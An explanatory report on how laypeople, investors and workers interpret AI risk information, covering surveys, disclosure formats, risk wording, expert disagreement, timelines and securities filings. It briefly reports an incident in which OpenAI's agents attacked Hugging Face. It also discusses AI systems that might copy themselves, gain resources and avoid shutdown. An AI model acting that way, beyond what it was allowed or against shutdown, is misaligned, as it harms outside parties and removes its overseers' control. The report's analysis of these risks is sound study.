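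People seem to know less about the risks they haven't experienced. In the same survey, 42% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Someone who agrees with that statement will struggle to understand a report on loss of control, and might assume, for example, that a person at OpenAI must have ordered the attack on Hugging Face. The survey took place nine months before that attack, so the figures may have changed since.

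These results suggest that intermediaries should explain different things for different risks. Most people already know that chatbots make mistakes, so they learn nothing new from a warning about it. But someone writing an article about loss of control may first have to explain that an AI agent can choose its own way of reaching a goal, including ways that nobody asked for.

### Shorter and plainer documents

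Nutrition labels have inspired several attempts to fit the main facts about an AI system on one page. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The card listed a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data, along with its risk level under the EU's AI Act.

Each participant considered two supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read licence plates in the car park. They read a card about one system and a full report about the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

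| | Email quality with the report | Email quality with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than the developers and compliance experts who used the report, so in this study the document made more difference than professional expertise. About 70% of the public participants preferred the card.

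The study did not directly test whether people understood what they had read. The raters gave higher scores to emails that covered risks, safeguards and other topics, and the card set these out under clear headings. A participant could therefore have earned a higher score by copying the headings without following the reasoning. The raters had also helped create the card, although they didn't know which emails were based on it.

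A supermarket camera is also easier to describe than a frontier model. The card could state an official risk level because the EU had already decided how to classify such systems. A card for a frontier model would have to rely on the judgement of the developer or an evaluator, and those judgements are often what readers most need to question. One developer in the study found the card a little simple and worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

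Bogucka and colleagues report that Bracamonte and others found a similar trade-off when they showed non-experts longer and shorter versions of a model card. People found the longer version harder to understand, but the shorter one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. That loss of trust may be reasonable, because readers who get less evidence have less reason to trust the system. But a company that wanted to appear trustworthy would have a reason to keep its documents long.

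Developers can avoid choosing between the two lengths by publishing both. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that presents test results in two ways, using the same records. Readers see a plain-language summary by default, and researchers can switch to a detailed view, which lists any missing information that someone would need to repeat a test. Interviewees liked the tool, and one said it saved a huge amount of time, but praise in interviews is weak evidence that the summaries work for the public. Lay readers also need to know when important information is missing, even if the full list belongs in the detailed view.

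Disclosures are hard to understand partly because their subjects are complicated, which is why Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording can make disclosure work. But some of the difficulty comes from the writing. Anthropic's summary describes the model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons in two sentences totaling 74 words, at about a grade 20 reading level. A plainer version might be: "This model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks it can't replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one, but isn't certain. The public version has safeguards meant to block such help."

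The plainer version scores at about a grade 8 reading level and keeps the main finding, the uncertainty and the safeguards. It leaves out the names of the thresholds, which specialists need but most other people don't. The plainer wording doesn't help readers judge whether Anthropic is right.

### Numbers and words for risk

People often misunderstand a risk even when they know every word in its description. Bogucka and colleagues cite research finding that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand a risk better when it is written as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". These readers also understand absolute risks better than relative ones.

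The regulator's test from earlier shows why counts can help. A reader who learns only that the test detects 80% of flaws could easily conclude that a flagged model has an 80% chance of a flaw. If the reader learns instead that the test flags 80 flawed models and 90 sound ones, they can see that the chance is less than half.

Uplift figures are especially hard to interpret when they are given as relative risks. "AI makes an attack 40% more likely to succeed" could describe a rise from 10 successes in 1,000 attempts to 14, or from 500 to 700. A reader needs the starting number to tell these apart.

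Developers often describe risk in words instead of numbers, and readers interpret the same words very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a probability range to each of its phrases. For example, "very likely" means at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested these phrases on people in 24 countries and found that readers generally took them to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

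Anthropic could use this method for "low" and "very low", although it may not have a number it trusts. Even a wide range would be more informative than a bare label. From "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", readers would learn both that Anthropic considers a catastrophe unlikely and that it is very unsure how unlikely. Critics could also dispute a range more easily than they can dispute "low".

A company that admits doubt may lose only a little trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a plain number, such as an unemployment figure, while others saw it with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

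These findings support giving a range when there is a reasonable basis for one. They may not carry over fully to AI catastrophes. Statisticians have established ways to calculate the uncertainty in an unemployment figure, but experts disagree even about how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a published range could make the estimate look more scientific than it is. The developer would need to say whether the range came from data or from staff judgement.

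### Whether information changes beliefs

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing their jobs to AI if they think it will happen sooner. They surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by a certain year (2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group), and a control group got no date.

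Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned or more supportive of policies such as job retraining and a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading any forecast increased concern about unemployment but had no effect on policy preferences. Only the 2060 forecast by itself significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because the earlier dates seemed less credible.

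UC Merced's news story about the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gave a confusing account of this result. It said near the top that a shorter timeline made people slightly more worried, but further down it reported that only the most distant date had a significant effect. Someone who read only the beginning would have learned roughly the opposite of what the study found, even though the university had direct access to one of the researchers.

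AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 500 Americans. They estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them.

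In an earlier and much smaller round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 of the 40 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the drop, since estimates rose in later rounds without them. That is plausible, but the sample was very small, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy".

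A much larger change appeared at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the subject with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% among 89 people who answered both surveys.

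| | Menon and Zhang | AI Impacts, main poll | Harvard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,440 American adults | About 500 Americans | 89 people who chose to attend |
| What they received | A short forecast with a date | One short argument | An hour of talk, debate and questions |
| Comparison group | People given no date | People given an irrelevant argument | None |
| Main result | Earlier dates did not raise concern | Average estimate rose by 1.3 points | Average estimate rose by about 6 points |
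| Share who didn't move | Not reported | 65% | 61% |

The Harvard figure of 20 points makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median couldn't land on 55% or 60%. If 49 of 100 people choose 60% or more, and two others then move up from 40–60% to 60–80%, the median jumps from 50% to 70%. The average, which doesn't jump this way, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

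Most of the Harvard audience didn't change their answers, as in the AI Impacts poll, and the shares were close. The big difference is that 33% of the Harvard audience moved up and only 7% moved down. An hour with a persuasive speaker may persuade people much more than a paragraph on a screen. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI causing human extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards. Nobody can separate these explanations without a comparison group.

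Prior knowledge also mattered. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten experts are too few to show a trend, but it makes sense that a familiar argument would have less effect.

How counterarguments were handled may explain another part of the difference. Kestin raised them in conversation, so Soares could answer each one before the audience voted again. The AI Impacts poll listed them below the argument without replies. A commenter on the poll suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the result would flip again. If it did, the order of the arguments would seem to matter more than their content.

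Political messages can also affect opinions. Battiston and colleagues showed some participants a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted the government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet both statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Bringing up the subject may have been enough to increase that support.

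Changing an opinion is also much easier than getting someone to act. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% signed when given a link.

### Why a changed mind isn't an informed one

Kestin and Soares call the changes in estimates at Harvard "belief updates", partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a convincing argument would make people more confident whether it was good or bad. The newcomers' confidence rose the most, after about an hour, and nobody tested what they had learned.

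As a simple check on understanding, the AI Impacts poll included an irrelevant argument among its eleven. It claimed to explain why AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI could contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it came third from last at raising their estimates of the risk, which suggests that they noticed its irrelevance more than their ratings implied. Asking people whether an argument is compelling is therefore a poor way to measure its effect, let alone whether they understood it.

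Participants also gave considerably lower estimates when they chose from buttons with ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number. Since the format can change answers that much, a shift of 1.3 points is very weak evidence of what people believe.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Another commenter on the poll pointed out that people may have moved towards the experts' figure. If so, someone who lowered her estimate after reading an argument for concern may still have understood it.

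Messages can also succeed because of their subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI and pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. The researchers want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, so they recommend campaigning on jobs and children. That may be good political advice, but a campaign that follows it could succeed without teaching people anything about loss of control.

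It may be equally hard to tell why people don't change their minds. They may have ignored the information, disbelieved it or already known it. A worker who had long expected AI to take her job by 2030 would have had no reason to react to Menon and Zhang's forecast. Someone who dismissed the 2026 date may have known little about AI or been good at judging forecasts.

A better test of understanding would check whether people respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. Researchers could tell two groups that 10% of models have a severe flaw and that a new model has passed a safety test with a 10% false-alarm rate. They would tell one group that the test catches 80% of flawed models, and the other that it catches 40%. People who understood this should lower their estimates of the chance that the new model is flawed to about 2.4% in the first group and 6.9% in the second. Few people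 would calculate those numbers exactly, but the first group should become noticeably less worried than the second. If both groups changed their estimates by the same amount, they would have reacted to the word "passed" and ignored the quality of the test.

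## What to believe when experts disagree

People who know the evidence on AI risk well still draw opposite conclusions from it. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put the chance of one from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 1% (both cited in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Someone who can't judge the evidence directly has to decide whom to believe, or how to act without settling the question.

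### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

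The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are easy to misread because they assume it happens this century. With the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't included, their forecast reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

AI Impacts, the group behind the poll of short arguments about extinction, also surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The two dates should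 be close, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. That is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

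| Forecaster | Event | When asked | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines can do every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

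Some of these forecasts are compatible, since a company could automate its AI research long before machines can do every job. But others conflict. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only about a 20% chance of something similar by 2039.

New evidence may explain part of that difference. The biggest influence on the November forecast was a METR report published after the institute's survey. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the report justifies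 moving a forecast by several years.

### What a 10% risk can mean

In its latest survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, without specifying a time frame. The median answer was 10%. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also mentions 10%, but as the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He called this "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the cumulative risk would reach about 54% by 2100. The risk per decade might change, but a 10% chance within a decade is more alarming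 than a 10% chance with no deadline.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from people who have worked at frontier developers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

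Williams's 70% estimate assumes that nobody regulates or slows AI, and that condition matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody does, and that the risk would be 10% if somebody did. The overall risk would then be 34%, less than half of Williams's figure. Williams may have other numbers in mind, so we can't work out his overall estimate from the 70% alone.

Other experts use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, and that five would still exceed 10% after practical safety measures. A loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

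A newspaper could truthfully write "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" about the estimates from Hinton, AI Impacts' researchers or the 272 experts. To understand the figure, a reader needs to know what would happen, by when and under what conditions.

### Whether surveys exaggerate the risk

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts' previous survey, whose median answer of 5% had led to headlines about AI wiping out humanity. Critics of such surveys often complain that asking about extinction encourages people to treat it as a serious possibility, and that worried researchers are more likely to answer.

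Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. The results give her some support on question wording. In the previous survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024)). The difference is noticeable, but even the lowest figure is high.

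All these questions mention extinction, though, so comparing them can't show how people answer when the question doesn't. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with AI Impacts, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

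The second complaint is harder to answer, because only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited took part. Of those who answered, 51% gave a risk of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%, and if they were ten times as likely, about 9%. Self-selection could therefore inflate the result a lot, but worried researchers would be a tiny fringe only if the difference in response rates were extreme. The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less.

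A survey's wording can also confuse the people who report it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 25% for "rapid" means the panellist expects a quarter of the panel to choose that option, not that rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to a note under its *Introducing LEAP*.

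### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that humans can always turn off, while the other expects advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation.

Experts who knew less about AI safety were generally less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of the experts surveyed were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gain control.

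Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But their scepticism could instead explain why they don't know it, if worried people read about AI safety and those who find its premises implausible stop early. Similarly, theologians are more likely than other people to believe in God, but few atheists would accept that as evidence that God exists. About 9% of Field's respondents were also safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship. They would be likely to know AI safety terms and to be more worried, so they may account for part of the link between knowledge and worry.

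The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The groups also overlap. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

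Field gave participants one of four short readings, a possible test of whether learning about AI safety makes experts more worried. Their views barely changed, even when the reading was a vivid warning about superintelligence. This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. But each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

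The Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 superforecasters and AI experts, some sceptical and some worried, much longer to persuade each other, in a project it called an adversarial collaboration. They debated the risk and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. One was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

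According to the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median sceptic at first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. The groups were much closer about the very long run, so they seem to have disagreed largely about how soon AI could become that dangerous. Most of the gap remained after long discussion, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments can't explain much of it. The sample was only 22 people, but the result suggests that a layperson shouldn't expect to settle the question by reading another article.

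### Five kinds of evidence for a layperson

The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Laypeople need experts because they can't check the claims themselves, so Goldman identified five other sources of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thought they could still notice whether one expert answers the other's objections. For example, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, argues that benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He reports that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.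 Naam is directly answering people who extrapolate from benchmarks. He also credits METR with recognising the gap between benchmarks and real work and working on it.

A layperson can also see a gap in the debate without resolving it. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI, while METR's estimate of faster progress is about Anthropic. Both could be right about the companies they describe, but readers can't check because the key evidence is redacted.

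Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question about extinction. Their typical answer matched the median of the human researchers, but the models probably repeated expert polls from their training data. Counting them as 241 more experts would mean counting the same polls many times.

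Experts can also rely on the same source. The AI Futures Project and several other forecasters shortened their timelines in November after reading the same METR report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but warned that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If METR's estimate is wrong, all these timelines are probably too short for the same reason. Sceptics can share sources too, such as the company data Naam uses.

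Credentials don't help much in choosing between the top experts. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are very worried about extinction, and LeCun is not. It is also unclear which credentials matter. Most of Field's experts knew machine learning well but not AI safety, while his safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning. Neither kind of expertise shows that someone can forecast how governments and companies will respond to a danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns against treating even a large expert survey as a reliable guide to the truth.

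### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

A frontier developer can gain from alarm, because a warning like OpenAI's about Astra is also an advertisement. Strict rules may cost a large company less, relative to its size, than they cost a small competitor. Safety nonprofits need donations and authors need readers, and both are easier to attract when people are frightened.

Developers also benefit from a calm public, which helps them avoid regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers. When LeCun dismissed the risk, he worked for a company that was spending heavily on AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check his account of private conversations, but it fits these incentives.

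Alarm about AI makes METR's work seem more important, but METR also has a reason not to offend AI companies, because it needs them to give it access. Mother Jones reports that this dependence leads critics to question whether METR can serve as a check on Anthropic.

Some experts acknowledge their own interests. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

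Almost all AI experts have some stake in the answer, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave hardly any experts. A more useful test of a statement is whether the speaker gave something up to make it. Coxon gave up his job, which is good evidence that he believes what he says. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere people are often wrong.

### Track records

Goldman considered track records especially useful because a layperson can often check a prediction later, even without understanding how the expert made it. Cautious forecasters have a fairly poor record of predicting the speed of AI progress.

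In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier tournament, participants predicted AI's scores on three tests by June 2025. Experts gave only 21%, 25% and 44% chances to the scores AI reached, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

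Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is best known for a 2021 essay about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay as remarkably accurate but lists some misses. For example, the US limited chip exports to China earlier than he predicted, and the surge in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The blog's author worked on *AI 2027* with him, so this isn't an independent assessment. Nobody knows how many similar essays from 2021 were wrong, and if enough people make detailed predictions, some will do well by luck.

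The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by about three to five years. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR then reported in November. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a forecaster who moves by more than a year in each direction is very uncertain. One reason is that people disagree about how to extend the same trend, which can lead to "vastly different predictions", according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

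Some apparent changes of mind are mistakes by journalists. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for the rapid acceleration it describes, but his median was 2028. According to Longterm Wiki, the project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later exaggerated the change by comparing old most-likely years with new medians.

A clear prediction with a date is the easiest kind to check. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. Suppose Anthropic meant 50%. If powerful AI arrives by then, that will favour Anthropic's judgement over Redwood's by about eight to one. If it doesn't, that will favour Redwood's by only about two to one, because Anthropic would also have given that result a 50% chance.

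None of these predictions is about extinction, which nobody has a track record of forecasting. A forecaster who was right about AI systems' test scores may still be wrong about whether humans can control those systems. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt that powerful AI is many decades away, but only a weak reason to accept any particular estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Acting without an agreed number

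Suppose two equally credible experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and 50%. The simple average is 25.5%. Another method takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives about 1 to 10, or a 9% risk.

The simple average makes sense if one expert is right, the other is wrong, and nobody can tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence, but it gives a very confident expert a lot of influence. If the sceptic said 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average would barely move, from 25.5% to 25%, while the geometric mean would fall from 9% to 1%. Such a large drop is reasonable if the sceptic has strong evidence but dangerous if the sceptic is overconfident.

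A decision may not depend on the method. Suppose the catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm and a safety measure would prevent it. A measure that costs 5 units is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%, and one that costs 15 units if the risk is above 15%.

| Cost of the measure | Expert at 1% | Geometric mean (9%) | Simple average (25.5%) | Expert at 50% | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
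| 0.5 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | 0 |
| 5 | Reject | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | 2 |
| 15 | Reject | Reject | Adopt | Adopt | 7 |
| 30 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Adopt | 10 |
| 60 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0 |

Both experts give the same advice about the cheapest and the most expensive measures, so their disagreement doesn't affect those decisions. They disagree about the measure that costs 5, but adopting it is justified under both averages of their estimates. Only the decision about the measure that costs 15 depends on how one combines the estimates.

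The last column assumes that each expert is equally likely to be right. Learning which one is right would be worth 2 units even for the measure that costs 5, because there is a 50% chance that the measure is a waste. A regulator could reasonably adopt the measure now and still pay for research that might show it is unnecessary.

Similarly, 72% of AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more research on AI safety, although their estimates of the risk varied enormously. Safety research costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, so even someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely can support the research. But respondents were split on which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

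A later poll of 103 researchers, in October 2026, found more support for caution. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 16% wanted a temporary halt. The sample was small and differed from the earlier one, so the poll doesn't prove that opinion has shifted.

Slowing AI could mean losing large benefits, such as new medicines, and the larger the lost benefits, the higher the risk has to be to justify a slowdown. Experts also disagree about those benefits. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% could disagree about a slowdown because one expects it to lose three times as much benefit as the other does.

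## What investors and workers can do with the information

Investors and workers can make many of their decisions without knowing which experts are right about extinction. Investors mainly want to know how AI will affect a company's value, and workers how it will affect their jobs. American companies already have to give investors some information under securities law, and workers some under the rules on mass layoffs.

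### What counts as material

A fact is "material" in American securities law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*.

Companies disclose material facts mainly in the prospectus they publish before selling shares to the public, in annual reports, and in Form 8-K, a short notice usually due within four business days of a major event. They don't have to announce every material fact immediately, but they can't leave one out if that would make their other statements misleading.

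The reasonable investor cares about the value of the shares, so harm to strangers is material only if it could also hurt the company. Suppose an Anthropic model caused $1 billion in property damage, roughly the level at which California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so paying for all the damage would cost it 0.05% of its value. Even a small incident can be material if it reveals poor management or leads to stricter regulation. But if the company didn't have to pay and kept its customers, the damage might not be material.

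Materiality covers an enormous disaster, but shareholders still have a reason to underrate it, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a company worth $2 trillion will cause $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $2 billion, so other people bear at least 80% of the risk.

In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), Strauss and O'Reilly argue that corporate filings should cover commercial risks to the company but not the risk of a runaway superintelligence. Such a rule is easier to enforce because courts and boards already understand effects on earnings and customers. But the two kinds of risk are harder to separate than the paper suggests. Nine months after it was published, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since faced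 a state lawsuit and paused some of its training.

### What companies file

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text. About two-thirds were positive, 18% were negative and 15% were neutral.

Tone is a rough measure, since a company announcing a new contract has little reason to discuss dangers in the same notice. The more important finding is that the filings rarely mentioned safety. The largest technology companies also made few filings, perhaps partly because an event has to be very large to matter to companies of that size. Amazon made 14 in almost three years, and Nvidia made 11.

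Annual reports increasingly mention AI risk, but usually in general terms. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis that found 56% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, listed AI as a risk in their 2024 reports. They want annual reports to include a section on how the company manages AI, and the 8-K, the form companies file to report major events, to include a separate item for AI incidents.

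Proponents of the AI disclosure item model it on a 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they credit with making companies' reports faster and easier to compare. That rule mainly covers attacks on a company's own systems and data, so it is a poor fit for cases where a developer's agents attack someone else. The AI item might also exclude a break-in that harmed only someone unconnected to the company, because it would apply when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances.

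### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so neither had to make these filings. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and listed its shares on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and no public prospectus has appeared.

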